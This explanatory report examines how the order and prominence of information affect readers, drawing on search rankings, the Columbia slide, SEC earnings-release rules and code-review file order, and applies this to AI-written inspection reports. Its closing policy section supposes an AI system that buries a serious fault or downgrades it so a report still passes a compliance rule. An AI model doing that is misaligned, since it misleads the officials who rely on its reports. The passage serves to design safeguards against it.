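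The calculation in the previous section assumed that the official's attention falls by the same proportion with each finding. If officials behave more like these searchers, the company can also hide the finding about the fire door through its choice of what to put first, because the first findings determine how far the official reads. An official who only wants to be reassured may stop after a convincing paragraph about the new boiler.

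The cascade model assumes that people never tire and never return to the list after a click. The order therefore affects which result a person clicks but not whether they click anything, as with the patient shopper in the model by Gossner and colleagues. Chapelle and Zhang relax both assumptions. In their model, a person may click a promising link, find the page disappointing and go back to the list. After each result that fails to satisfy them, they continue with probability γ and otherwise give up.

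Chapelle and Zhang tested this on 58 million search sessions from the United Kingdom by predicting how often people would click a page in first place from their behaviour when it appeared lower down. The predictions were most accurate with γ at 0.9. At that value, a person who finds nothing worth clicking has a 90% chance of moving on from each result to the next, and so a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching the tenth. The model doesn't account for people who click results out of order, and Chapelle and Zhang discarded the sessions in which this happened, about 3% of the total.

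### Lists in an arbitrary order

Search engines rank results by expected relevance, so researchers have to change the order to measure its effect. Some lists of academic papers are already in an arbitrary order. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, announces new working papers in a weekly email, which listed them in an effectively random order. The email went to more than 23,000 subscribers, according to the Stockholm School of Economics. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues found in *It's Good to Be First* that the papers listed first were about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and later cited. They think the best explanation is that busy readers skim the list and concentrate on the first few papers.

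Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2015) report in *It's Good to be First*, an earlier version of the study, that papers further down the list got fewer views and downloads but not fewer citations, so some of the lost readers would probably never have cited the paper. They also found that the last paper on the list gained views, downloads and citations. The pattern held for readers at academic institutions, which suggests that expertise doesn't protect people from position effects when they are deciding what to open.

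The physics preprint server arXiv is a similar case, except that authors can influence their place. Its daily announcements list new papers by time of submission, so an author who submits at the right moment can get the top spot. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) found that astrophysics papers in first place had a median number of citations 83% higher than papers lower down. For papers that reached first place by accident, the advantage was 44%. Authors who aim for the top may have better papers or promote them harder, so when people can influence the order of a list, the raw difference in citations can't be attributed to position alone.

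Even 44% is a large advantage for an accident of timing that affects one day's announcement, since citations accumulate over years. *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) found that in two large communities of theoretical physicists, papers near the end of the list also gained readers and citations, and that this boost was almost as large as the one near the beginning. In one of these communities, papers that were last because their authors submitted just before the deadline did better than papers that were last by chance.

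These results may not carry over to inspection reports. Each reader of the NBER email wanted a few interesting papers and could safely ignore the rest, but the official is supposed to consider every finding.

In a column for VoxEU, the NBER researchers suggest randomizing the order of such lists. The email's order was already effectively random, but every subscriber received the same one, so one paper had an advantage with all of them. A separate random order for each subscriber would spread that advantage evenly. This would be fairer to authors, but it wouldn't make anybody read more papers or much help a reader who needs to find a particular one.

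### What people open and what they choose

Position could affect whether people examine an item, or how they judge it once they have. Raluca Ursu's 2018 study *The Power of Rankings* separates these effects with data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some customers hotels in a random order. Customers were more likely to open a hotel's page if the hotel was near the top, but once they had opened the page, the hotel's position didn't affect whether they booked it.

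Ursu's result seems to conflict with the trust bias that Joachims and colleagues found, perhaps because the two studies measured different decisions. The Cornell students chose between results after reading a few lines of text about each, so Google's ranking was a useful clue to the quality of the pages. Ursu's customers decided whether to book after seeing a full page about the hotel, when its place in the list added little information. Position may matter most when people have little else to go on. However, customers who open a hotel far down the list may be especially keen on it, which could hide a small effect of position on judgment.

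If the same holds for inspection reports, an official who reads the finding about the fire door will judge it much the same wherever it appears. Order may still matter somewhat, because the belief-updating studies described earlier suggest that people who score items one after another often give the latest one extra weight. The comparison is also imperfect because a hotel page contains far more than a one-line finding. An official who skims a finding's heading and decides not to read further is more like the Cornell students.

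### Search rankings and voting preferences

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson asked whether the order of search results could influence how people vote. Their 2015 paper *The search engine manipulation effect and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* describes five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In the American experiments, participants read short descriptions of the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, whom few Americans knew well, and said whom they would vote for. They then researched the candidates on a mock search engine for up to fifteen minutes and stated their preference again.

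An online experiment gave 2,100 participants access to the same 30 search results in different orders. For one group, results favouring one candidate came first and those favouring the opponent came last. A second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw a mixed order. In the two groups with biased rankings, the number of people who supported the candidate their ranking favoured rose by 37.1%. This is a relative increase, so if half of them had supported that candidate at first, about 69% would do so afterwards, a rise of 19 percentage points.

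Only 8.6% of the people in the biased groups of that experiment showed any sign of noticing the bias, and those who did were no less affected by it. In one of the laboratory experiments, Epstein and Robertson disguised the bias by placing a result that favoured the other candidate near the top, and nobody noticed it.

The same researchers tested warnings with David Lazer and Christo Wilson in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017). Without a warning, preferences shifted by 39.0%, close to the original result. An alert that the ranking was biased reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed alert reduced it to 13.8%. People who saw an alert also spent more time on lower results. Only alternating between results that favoured each candidate eliminated the effect. The warnings also depended on somebody knowing that the order was biased.

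It is much less certain that a search engine could shift an election by anything like this amount. The Americans in the study were judging foreign politicians they knew almost nothing about, had no other source of information, and answered immediately after one search session. Real voters hear about candidates for months from friends, news and advertising, and many have already made up their minds. The experiment in India partly addressed this by studying eligible voters during the country's 2014 national election, and the effect there was considerably smaller. The experiments did not examine whether any search company had biased its results this way.

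In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Tim Draws and colleagues tested whether the order of search results changes opinions directly. They showed people with mild opinions on debated topics a set of results that was balanced overall, and varied how strongly the ranking favoured one side. The ranking made no detectable difference to how much people's attitudes changed. Exploratory analysis suggested instead that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the results they had examined. This fits Ursu's finding about hotels. A biased ranking may persuade people mainly because they never open the pages at the bottom. If so, a reader who opened an equal number of pages from each side would be fairly well protected.

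### When an AI answer comes first

Many searches now show a short AI-written answer above the list of links. In a July 2025 analysis, the Pew Research Center looked at the browsing of 900 American adults in March of that year. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

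In the cascade model, the AI answer is a new first result that can satisfy people without a click. If it satisfied about half of those who would otherwise have clicked something, it would cause a drop of roughly this size. Every link below would lose the same proportion of its clicks, so the first link would still get more clicks than the fifth. Pew's totals don't test this prediction because they don't break down the loss by rank.

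The comparison also doesn't prove that the summaries caused the whole drop. Google showed them more often for long searches and for searches phrased as questions, and people who ask a simple question may not need to open another page anyway. An experiment that randomly hid the summaries from some users would give a better estimate of their effect.

Someone who reads only a search engine's AI-generated answer lets a language model choose the sources, and the model may have position biases of its own. In an ordinary list, anyone who scrolls down can see the page in ninth place. If the answer omits what that page contains, the reader has less reason to scroll. The order of sentences in the answer also directs some of the attention that the order of links used to direct.

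## The Boeing slide on the Columbia foam strike

A technical report, unlike a page of search results, has authors who know the subject and usually know who will read it. They can still put a decisive fact last without meaning to hide it. In January 2003, engineers assessing damage to the space shuttle Columbia presented a slide whose last line undermined its title. Eight days later the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. The investigators reprinted the slide in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), with notes by Edward Tufte of Yale University, an expert on presenting information.

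### What the engineers had to find out

Columbia lifted off on 16 January. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Film analysts at NASA noticed the strike the next day, but no camera had a clear view of it. Engineers from NASA and two contractors, Boeing and United Space Alliance, formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage to the shuttle's heat shield. According to the Board, managers gave the team no guidance except that its results were due on 24 January.

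Boeing's analysts estimated from the film that the foam measured either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6 inches and was travelling at about 500 miles an hour. They put these figures into Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles on the shuttle's underside. Engineers had checked Crater against tests with projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. It had predicted more damage than the projectiles caused, so they called it "conservative". The engineer who ran it for Columbia had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam.

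Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium frame to the heat of re-entry. The team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests and ignored a stronger layer at the base of each tile. The first reason depends on Crater also overestimating the damage from much larger pieces of foam, which nobody had tested.

### Eleven lines on one slide

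The slide explained why the team thought Crater's prediction was too high. The Board counted eleven simple sentences on the slide, arranged in a six-level hierarchy. The table restates each one in plain words and shows which line it was indented under.

| Line | Meaning | Placed under | Likely effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (title) | Test data suggest that the estimates err on the safe side | – | Reassuring |
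| 2 | The team reviewed the foam tests behind Crater and some other data | Line 1 | Neutral |
| 3 | Crater predicted far more penetration of the tile coating than the tests produced | Line 2 | Reassuring |
| 4 | Whether foam gets through the coating depends on its speed | Line 3 | Neutral |
| 5 | The speed needed depends on the size of the piece | Line 4 | Neutral |
| 6 | Soft foam needs a lot of energy to break the hard coating | Line 3 | Reassuring |
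| 7 | With enough mass and speed, it can break the coating | Line 6 | Worrying |
| 8 | Foam that gets through can do serious damage | Line 3 | Worrying |
| 9 | A little more energy can then do much more damage | Line 8 | Worrying |
| 10 | Conditions on this flight were far outside the tests | Line 2 | Worrying |
| 11 | The foam was 1,920 cubic inches, and the test pieces were 3 | Line 10 | Worrying |

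Five lines are worrying and only three are reassuring, but the three reassuring lines come first. The engineers also placed the warnings in lines 7 to 9 under the statement that Crater exaggerates, so a reader could easily take them as minor qualifications. Line 10 largely cancels line 3, because a formula's record in small tests is weak evidence about a case far outside them. The two lines have the same rank, but six lines separate them.

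The slide's title is "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A hurried manager could take this to mean the tiles were probably in better condition than predicted. Tufte notes that "conservatism" refers to the choice of models for predicting damage, not to the damage itself. He proposed the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead.

He also criticized the wording. The engineers used "significant" or "significantly" five times, for anything from a detectable difference in a test to damage that would kill the crew. In line 7, the "it" in "it is possible" refers to damage to the tiles. They wrote cubic inches in three ways. In line 11 they called the foam "ramp", after the part of the tank it came from, so a reader had to know that the ramp was the debris.

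The larger of Boeing's two estimates of the foam's size, 20 × 16 × 6 inches, comes to 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times the 3 cubic inches of the largest test pieces. The smaller estimate, 20 × 20 × 2 inches, comes to 800 cubic inches, or about 267 times. After the accident the Board settled on 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times. In that line the engineers gave the volumes of the foam and the test pieces but not the ratio, and they didn't spell out that Crater's prediction was therefore unreliable.

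Boeing's analysts could describe the foam vividly when asked. The day before the briefing, Calvin Schomburg, a NASA tile expert, asked them why they wanted pictures of the wing. They told him that something the size of a large cooler had hit it at 500 miles an hour.

The slide contains only about 120 words, which most people can read in under a minute, so fatigue is a poor explanation for missing its last line. Readers could reach that line much more easily than the ninth finding in a long inspection report. The line's low rank and cryptic wording probably mattered more than its position. Someone who read all eleven lines could still have taken the title as the slide's conclusion.

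### From forty minutes to three

The team presented its slides at 7 a.m. on 24 January to Don McCormack, who managed the Mission Evaluation Room, the engineering support group for the flight. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. The briefing took 40 minutes, even after heavy cuts to fit the schedule.

An hour later, McCormack summarized it for the Mission Management Team, which Linda Ham chaired and which made the decisions about the flight. The foam was the third topic, and he had about three minutes and no slides. In the transcript the Board printed, McCormack called Crater the official evaluation tool and said he was "jumping to the conclusion". He said the tiles might have significant damage, but the analysis did not indicate that heat would burn through the wing. He added that the foam's size, where it had hit and at what angle were all very uncertain. He didn't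 say that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the test pieces. Ham restated his conclusion as a matter of repairs after landing and asked for questions, and nobody raised a technical one. The official minutes of the meeting omitted the foam strike.

The managers at that meeting therefore heard about the analysis without seeing the slide, although Tufte notes that the slide also circulated by email. Its layout could have influenced them there only through McCormack. Someone who has to cut 40 minutes to three will naturally keep the titles and conclusions and drop the indented lines, so a heading can determine what reaches people who never see the page.

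But McCormack had another source for the missing fact. At the 7 a.m. briefing, the engineers had stressed that the foam was far larger than anything in Boeing's database and that they didn't know where it had hit. Some of them later told the investigators that managers had focused on the answer instead of the uncertainties behind it.

### Slides in place of technical papers

Neither McCormack's group nor the Mission Management Team asked for a written technical paper on the foam analysis. This seems to have been normal at NASA. During its investigation, the Board was surprised to receive similar slides from NASA officials in place of technical reports. It concluded that the "endemic use" of briefing slides instead of technical papers illustrated NASA's "problematic methods of technical communication". It argued that condensing an analysis to fit a slide inevitably loses information, and that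 a line's placement can misrepresent its importance.

The investigators contrasted this with the United States Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which doesn't accept slides as a substitute for completed staff work. Its contractors put technical recommendations in formal written reports that other experts review, and its leaders insist on hearing minority opinions. The programme had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Written reports aren't the only reason for that record, because the Navy's training, funding and lines of authority also differed from NASA's.

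In a paper, engineers have to connect their claims in full sentences. An engineer who had to write a paragraph on why Crater's prediction was too high would have found it harder to cite the small tests and then mention, seven lines later, that they didn't apply. Even so, a busy manager may read only the paper's summary, and the writers can bury a problem on page 30.

Tufte went further than the investigators and blamed the software. In an online discussion, *Columbia Accident Investigation Board* (Tufte, 2003), he called PowerPoint "inherently defective" and cited his own study of several thousand slides. Several readers disagreed. One, a communications consultant, replied that the unclear pronouns and faulty logic would have been just as bad in a word-processed document. Another drafted a plain version in three bullet points: the tests used small pieces of foam, the piece that hit Columbia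 was much larger, and the engineers didn't know how much damage it could cause. His version shows that the format allows a clear warning, although he understated the difference in size as 10 to 20 times.

A third reader asked for independent evidence that people learn less from slides than from other methods. Tufte replied that the investigators' experience was "a fairly clean test" of PowerPoint. It was not a clean test, because they had no similar accident investigation without slides for comparison. Their criticism of NASA's reporting remains valid without his more general claim about the software.

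### Whether the layout changed the decision

Managers had largely made up their minds before the engineers presented the slide. On 17 January, before any analysis had begun, senior managers were saying that the foam posed no safety problem. Ham told a meeting on 21 January that she didn't think much could be done about it during the flight. NASA staff made three separate requests for pictures of the wing from military telescopes or satellites, but Ham stopped the effort to get them on 22 January. The next day a flight director wrote to the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". The slide can't have caused any of this, though a clearer one might have led managers to reconsider.

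The Board found many other reasons for the managers' confidence. Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance issue. They were also under pressure to launch a section of the space station by 19 February 2004, and a serious foam problem would have delayed the next flight. Engineers who wanted pictures had to show that the pictures were mandatory, which was difficult to do without them. The Board said in its opening statement that NASA's management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

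Design Observer (2003), a design website, complained soon after the accident that Tufte "again wants to blame bad information design". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarizes an organizational explanation by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, the normalization of deviance, in which people who see a fault many times without disaster gradually redefine it as normal. On this account, managers who regarded foam strikes as routine would probably have seen nothing urgent in a well-designed slide either.

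The two explanations are compatible. In a passage that Tufte quotes, from a chapter that Vaughan largely wrote, the investigators said that the slide's headings and arrangement "served to highlight what management already believed". A manager who expected good news found it in the title and had little reason to study the last line. The layout may have mattered mainly because it made it easy for managers to keep believing what they already believed.

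There is no sign that the engineers meant to hide the size of the foam. They wanted pictures of the wing, and the difference in size was one of their best arguments, so they had good reason to make it prominent. The reassuring title also matched their opinion. The Board reports that they concluded from their limited analysis that there was no threat to the flight. When a manager asked several engineers on 27 January whether they agreed, all of them did, although most still wanted pictures. They still steered attention as this report defines it, because the definition does not require intent, whether or not manipulation does.

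The slides left out some of what managers needed. The team considered adding a slide about its wish for pictures but dropped the idea after learning that it wouldn't get any. The briefing also dealt mainly with the tiles, but the fatal hole was in one of the reinforced carbon panels along the wing's leading edge. For those panels the team used a similar formula, based on tests with small cylinders of ice, which predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate. One of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees, but the engineers judged that foam wouldn't get through because it is lighter than ice. The investigators found that managers never received a full account of the assumptions behind this analysis. Moving line 11 to the top of the tile slide would not have corrected that omission, but it might have made someone ask whether the panel estimate had the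 same weakness.

The records show what the engineers wrote, when managers ruled out pictures and what McCormack told them, but not what he would have said if the slide had opened with the difference in size, because nobody gave him that version. Researchers could tell half of a group of experienced managers that earlier foam strikes had been harmless, then show each manager one of the two versions at random and ask whether to request pictures. The results would show how much the layout matters and whether a clear slide can still change the mind of someone who expects good news.

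## Company earnings releases and the rules on prominence

Unlike the engineers who assessed the foam strike on Columbia, managers announcing a company's earnings may well have a reason to play down a bad number, since they often own shares and the announcement can move the share price within minutes. Researchers can record where each number appears in an announcement and compare that with how the price moves afterwards. The United States also has rules about where the numbers go.

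### Official and adjusted earnings

American listed companies have to calculate their earnings under Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), a common set of accounting rules. Many also publish a second figure, called adjusted, pro forma or non-GAAP earnings, which leaves out costs that managers consider unrepresentative. If a furniture maker has a GAAP loss of $5 million in a quarter after spending $12 million on closing a factory, leaving out that cost gives it an adjusted profit of $7 million.

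Both figures are true, but an investor who wants to predict next year's profit may prefer the adjusted one, because the cost of closing the factory won't recur. The adjusted figure is less useful if the company closes a factory every year. Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, complained to the magazine CFO that some companies excluded restructuring costs year after year.

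### Which figure comes first

Bowen, Davis and Matsumoto (2004), in *Emphasis on Pro Forma versus GAAP Earnings in Quarterly Press Releases*, read 1,518 earnings releases from 253 companies for the same three quarters of 2001 and 2002. They scored each earnings figure from 5 if it appeared in the headline down to 2 if it appeared only in the financial tables at the end, and 1 if it was missing. The adjusted (pro forma) figure appeared in 20% of headlines and the official (GAAP) figure in 9%. The official figure appeared only in the tables in 17% of releases, and the adjusted figure in 2%.

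Companies gave a figure more emphasis when it had risen from the same quarter a year earlier. They also favoured the adjusted figure when it turned an official loss into a profit, as it did for the furniture maker. These shifts were modest, at most about 8 percentiles in the ranking of emphasis.

Individual companies changed which figure they emphasized as their results changed. Managers may lead with the figure that tells investors more, and in a 2001 survey that Bowen and colleagues cite, 76% of portfolio managers called adjusted figures at least somewhat useful. But the more informative figure probably stays the same from one quarter to the next, so this motive is unlikely to explain the changes in emphasis.

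Investors responded more strongly to adjusted earnings when the figure was easy to find. When it was in the headline or the first two paragraphs, companies with the best change in adjusted earnings ranked about 30 percentiles higher on three-day share return than those with the worst. When it was further down, the gap was about 17 percentiles. A similar comparison for the official figure was too imprecise to rule out chance.

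These are correlations, so the emphasized figures may simply have deserved a stronger response. An experiment by Elliott, described by Bowen and colleagues, avoids this problem. Inexperienced investors judged a company's performance more favourably when its adjusted earnings came before its official ones. Professional analysts were affected only in certain conditions, such as when the company reported an official loss and an adjusted profit. Trading records also suggest that experience matters. *Pro Forma Disclosure and Investor Sophistication*, which uses trade size to tell small investors from professionals, reports that less sophisticated investors relied more on releases that contained an adjusted figure, while more sophisticated investors relied less on them.

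### Numbers in the headline

A company can also draw attention to its earnings by putting numbers in the headline, as in "Acme's earnings per share up 30%" rather than "Acme reports fourth-quarter results". Huang, Nekrasov and Teoh (2018), in *Headline Salience, Managerial Opportunism, and Over- and Underreactions to Earnings*, counted the numbers in the headlines of 14,749 annual earnings releases from 1998 to 2008, excluding dates and capping the count at three per headline. About 72% of the headlines had none.

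They sorted companies into ten groups by how far earnings had beaten or missed analysts' forecasts. Over the three days around the announcement, shares in the top group outperformed those in the bottom group by 4.3 percentage points on average. Each extra number in the headline widened this gap by 1.4 points, or about a third. Percentages had almost twice the effect of other numbers, perhaps because readers don't have to compare "up 30%" with last year's figure.

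The boost reversed over the next sixty days, when each extra number was associated with a 2.2-point fall in the gap. Both effects appeared only among companies that had beaten the forecasts. The reversal was larger than the original boost, and a simple overreaction to the headline wouldn't explain the excess. One possible explanation is that, among companies with good news, those with more numbers in the headline had earnings increases that were less likely to last, which may also have left their shares overpriced.

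Managers seem to consider their own shareholdings when they choose headlines. Huang and colleagues found more numbers in the headlines of companies whose executives and directors sold more shares, net of purchases, in the following month. A one-standard-deviation increase in net share sales was associated with 9% higher odds of a more numerical headline.

This could have happened because a striking headline raised the price and the managers then decided to sell. The researchers therefore also looked at shares and options that had recently vested, which the chief executive was now free to sell or exercise. Companies usually set vesting dates years in advance, so a headline can't affect them. When the sensitivity of this newly vested pay to the share price was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a more numerical headline were 31% higher.

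The pattern reversed when managers stood to gain from a low share price. An option often lets a manager later buy shares at the market price on the day of the award, so a lower price that day makes the option more valuable. Companies that were about to award their chief executive more options used fewer numbers in their headlines. These patterns are hard to explain if managers were thinking only of the reader, though they don't measure how much money the managers made.

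### Whether investors are right to follow the order

Cheng, Roulstone and Van Buskirk (2018), in *Are Investors Influenced by the Order of Information in Earnings Press Releases?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about managers. They scored how positive each sentence of a release was and compared the opening sentences with the whole document. Good news tended to come first. This was more common when investors had been too pessimistic about future earnings, so the order contained real information. It wasn't more common at companies with possible signs of manipulation, such as habitually just meeting forecasts or later having to correct their accounts.

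Share prices rose more when the good news came early, even after the researchers allowed for the earnings surprise and the tone of the whole release. Prices then kept drifting in the same direction until the next announcement. If investors had been fooled, prices should have fallen back. Cheng and colleagues conclude that investors, if anything, give too little weight to what managers put first.

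Both studies found that prominence affects prices, but they differ on whether investors overreact. Both could be right, because they measured different things. A manager might, for example, order the text sensibly and still put a flattering number in the headline. As in the earlier model of the property company, trusting the order makes sense when enough senders are honest. Cheng and colleagues warn that their result describes how managers behave now, and they leave open whether investors would notice if managers began to put undeserving news first.

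Neither study assigned the headlines at random. Umar, in a University of Chicago dissertation, comes closer to an experiment. Headlines varied at random on Seeking Alpha, a website for investors, and an increase of one standard deviation in their length reduced views by 12%. For earnings releases, he used the fact that a company with a long name tends to have a long title whatever its news. An increase of one standard deviation in title length reduced trading by 5% and made prices underreact by 0.4 percentage points, a gap that closed within a month. This is evidence that the form of a headline affects the market, provided the length of a company's name doesn't affect trading in some other way.

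Many traders are now computer programs. A program could read a whole release without a lapse in attention, but it may have only milliseconds to trade ahead of others. Huang and colleagues point out that a program can process numbers in a headline faster than a long text. It might therefore act on the headline before it has read the rest. Their data end in 2008, two years before the software they mention became available, so their results don't show how that software responds to headlines.

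### The equal-prominence rule

In early 2003 the SEC adopted Regulation G, which requires companies to show how they got from the official (GAAP) figure to the adjusted one. A related rule, Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, covers prominence. According to Deloitte's *Appendix F — Regulation S-K, Item 10(e)*, a company that includes an adjusted figure in a filing must present the most directly comparable GAAP figure "with equal or greater prominence". The prominence requirement also applies to earnings releases that companies submit to the SEC.

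The phrase is vague, so the SEC's staff have published examples of what they consider a violation. The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), last updated in December 2022, objects when a company:

- puts the adjusted figure before the official one, or leaves the official one out, including in a headline
- emphasizes the adjusted figure with bold or larger type
- calls the adjusted figure "record performance" or "exceptional" without describing the official one at least as prominently
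- gives charts or tables of adjusted figures without equally prominent ones of the official figures
- discusses the adjusted figure without a similar discussion of the official one in an equally prominent place
- starts the calculation that links the two figures with the adjusted one.

Suppose the furniture maker's headline is "Record adjusted profit of $7 million". This headline omits the official loss and praises the adjusted figure, so it goes against two of the examples. The headline "Net loss of $5 million, adjusted profit of $7 million", all in the same type, would probably be acceptable.

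The examples are easy to check, but their legal force is less clear. An article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, notes that Item 10(e) doesn't say the GAAP figure must come first, and that the SEC says its staff's interpretations are not rules. In practice, the staff read companies' filings and write to companies whose filings fall short. In one letter, included in Deloitte's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Metrics*, the staff tell a company that it discussed an adjusted figure before its net loss and ask it to reverse the order.

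The staff also accept that prominence has limits as a remedy. In their view, an adjusted figure can be so misleading that even a detailed explanation of every adjustment wouldn't fix it. Their examples of potentially misleading figures include those that leave out normal, recurring cash operating costs, which is close to Turner's complaint.

### What changed when the regulator intervened

Companies changed their releases before the rule existed. In December 2001, two months after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron broke, the SEC warned that fraud laws also covered adjusted earnings. A month later it brought a case against Trump Hotels over an earnings release. According to the publication CFO, the punishment amounted to an instruction not to do it again, and an SEC official said the case was not a judgment on adjusted figures as such. The table shows the changes in the releases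 that Bowen and colleagues studied.

| Share of releases | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Official figure mentioned before the adjusted one | 19% | 51% |
| Official figure in the headline | 7% | 12% |
| Adjusted figure in the headline | 24% | 15% |
| More emphasis on the adjusted figure | 55% | 28% |
| More emphasis on the official figure | 13% | 34% |

This is a large change for a single year, but it can't all be attributed to the SEC's warning. After Enron, investors were suspicious of flattering accounts whatever the regulator said. The researchers had also chosen companies that were using adjusted figures in early 2001, and some would probably have used them less a year later anyway. Companies that the press covered more heavily moved further towards the official figure, which suggests that publicity mattered as well.

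The problem persisted after 2003. Nelson (2022), in *CorpFin staff issues new and revised C&DIs on non-GAAP financial measures*, reports that the SEC's staff updated their guidance in 2016, commented extensively on companies' compliance afterward, and still had the same concern about prominence when they revised the guidance in 2022.

Companies can also follow the rule while drawing attention away from earnings. Bowen and colleagues found that technology companies and companies with a history of losses gave more prominence to their revenue. Revenue is usually an official figure, so the furniture maker could lawfully write "Sales up 12%" in its headline and mention both the loss and the adjusted profit further down. The rule covers only the relative prominence of the two earnings figures, so the company doesn't have to put either of them first.

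### The buried facts doctrine

US courts apply a more general principle, the buried facts doctrine, under which a disclosure is inadequate if the way it is presented conceals or obscures the information. Inquirer Business' *Buried facts doctrine in securities regulation* (2015), citing a 2001 federal appeals court decision, explains that this can happen when a company buries a fact in a very long document or scatters related facts so that a reasonable investor doesn't see how they fit together. According to Delaware Litigation's *No equitable relief for missed notice of meeting* (2006), one court gave the example of an important fact in a footnote on the next-to-last page of a prospectus.

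In *Alan L. Spielman v. General Host Corporation*, General Host had offered its own securities for shares in Armour. Its prospectus implied that General Host would gain operating control of Armour and could then raise Armour's dividends and sell its assets. But Armour had a staggered board, so only some directors came up for election each year, and its voting system helped minority shareholders win seats. Both make it harder for a new owner to take control quickly. The prospectus disclosed these facts in an annex, which it referred to under the heading "Information Concerning Armour". The court said it did not rely on this disclosure by itself to cure the misleading impression in the main text. That remark did not settle whether General Host was liable.

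A Delaware court reached the opposite result on an appendix in a case known as *TCG*. The plaintiff sought a preliminary injunction, alleging that a proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before a vote, didn't disclose important facts clearly enough. The company had attached its annual report as an appendix and referred to it throughout the statement. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (2020), the court found the disclosures "adequate in detail and reasonably accessible to an interested shareholder" and refused the injunction.

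The cases suggest that an appendix can be an adequate place for a fact that adds to the main text, but may not be for one that corrects it. If the property company wrote on page 1 that the building was safe to evacuate and mentioned the fire door in an annex, it would be in a similar position to General Host. If it made no such claim and page 1 directed the official to the annex, it would be closer to the company in *TCG*. Even the second arrangement would do little to help an official with fifteen minutes. The Delaware court asked whether an interested shareholder could find the facts, but the market studies suggest that many investors respond to whatever is easiest to find.

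### What a similar rule for AI reports would need

The equal-prominence rule is workable because accountants had already defined the official figure. The SEC only has to compare where the adjusted figure and its official counterpart appear, without deciding which facts about a company matter most. Most reports by AI systems contain no such pair, so somebody would have to define one before a similar rule could apply.

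A city could rate types of building fault in advance and count a blocked fire exit as serious. It could then require inspection reports to give the number of serious faults in the same sentence as any overall verdict, such as "the building is in good condition". An AI system could comply by writing "in good condition, with one serious fault", and the official would know to look for the fault. A simple program could check the wording of thousands of reports, but it would also need the inspector's original ratings. Otherwise, an AI system that rated the faults itself could call the blocked exit minor and still comply.

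Such a rule would have two weaknesses. First, the AI system could avoid giving an overall verdict and open with the new boiler, much as the furniture maker could open with its sales. To prevent this, the city would have to require the count of serious faults at the top of every report, whether or not the report contained a verdict. Second, the rule covers only the faults that somebody anticipated. Before Columbia's flight, nobody would have written a rule requiring engineers to state the size of the foam relative to the test pieces. But somebody might have required every prediction to state how far the case lay outside the tests behind it, which would have put the same fact beside the reassuring title.

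A general standard like the buried facts doctrine could cover problems nobody anticipated, and the European Union's rules on manipulative AI also rely on general terms. But a court applies such a standard to one document at a time, usually after someone has found the buried fact and complained. A city with thousands of AI-written reports could use the specific rule to check all of them. People could apply the general standard to a random sample, comparing each report in it with the inspector's notes. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

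## Code review: file order and the size of a change

In code review, the software usually sets the order in which a reviewer sees the changed files. Programmers propose a change to shared code as a pull request, a set of edits that usually covers several files. A colleague reads the edits, comments on particular lines, and then approves the request or asks for changes. GitHub and Gerrit, two widely used review tools, list the changed files alphabetically by folder and name. A reviewer therefore sees org/Controller.java before org/Model.java, even if the second is more likely to contain a bug.

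Alphabetical order is nearly arbitrary, like the order of papers in the NBER's email, but file names carry some information. For example, test files tend to come late in the alphabet, and reviewers comment less on tests anyway.

### Fewer comments further down the list

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. Only 26,685 had a review comment from a person. In pull requests with two to ten files, the later a file appeared, the fewer comments it tended to get. The correlation was −0.203, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that comments always fell with position.

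Comments often lead to new edits, which attract further comments. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with only the first version of each pull request, and the correlation weakened to −0.152. Position still mattered after they controlled for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test.

*Impact of number of files on number of review comments*, a reanalysis of the same data on the blog Shape of Code, estimates that each file received about 16% fewer comments than the one before it. At that rate, the fifth file gets half as many comments as the first, and the ninth gets a quarter. The estimate is rough, since the model behind it explains only 36% of the variation in comments.

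The pattern also appears in a commercial project, IntelliJ IDEA, a program for writing code. In *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023) collected 51,566 of the project's reviews and analysed the 9,475 that were suitable. The correlation between position and comments was weaker, at −0.121, but in the same direction.

Comments are only an indirect sign of attention, because a reviewer may read a file closely and find nothing to say. Only an experiment can show whether a file's position affects which bugs reviewers find.

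### Two bugs in five files

Fregnan and colleagues ran an online experiment with 106 participants, most of them software developers. Each reviewed a change to five Java files of 44 to 63 lines, without knowing that two of the files contained a planted bug. One of these two files, chosen at random, came first and the other came last. The researchers moved the files by renaming them, so the list was alphabetical in both versions.

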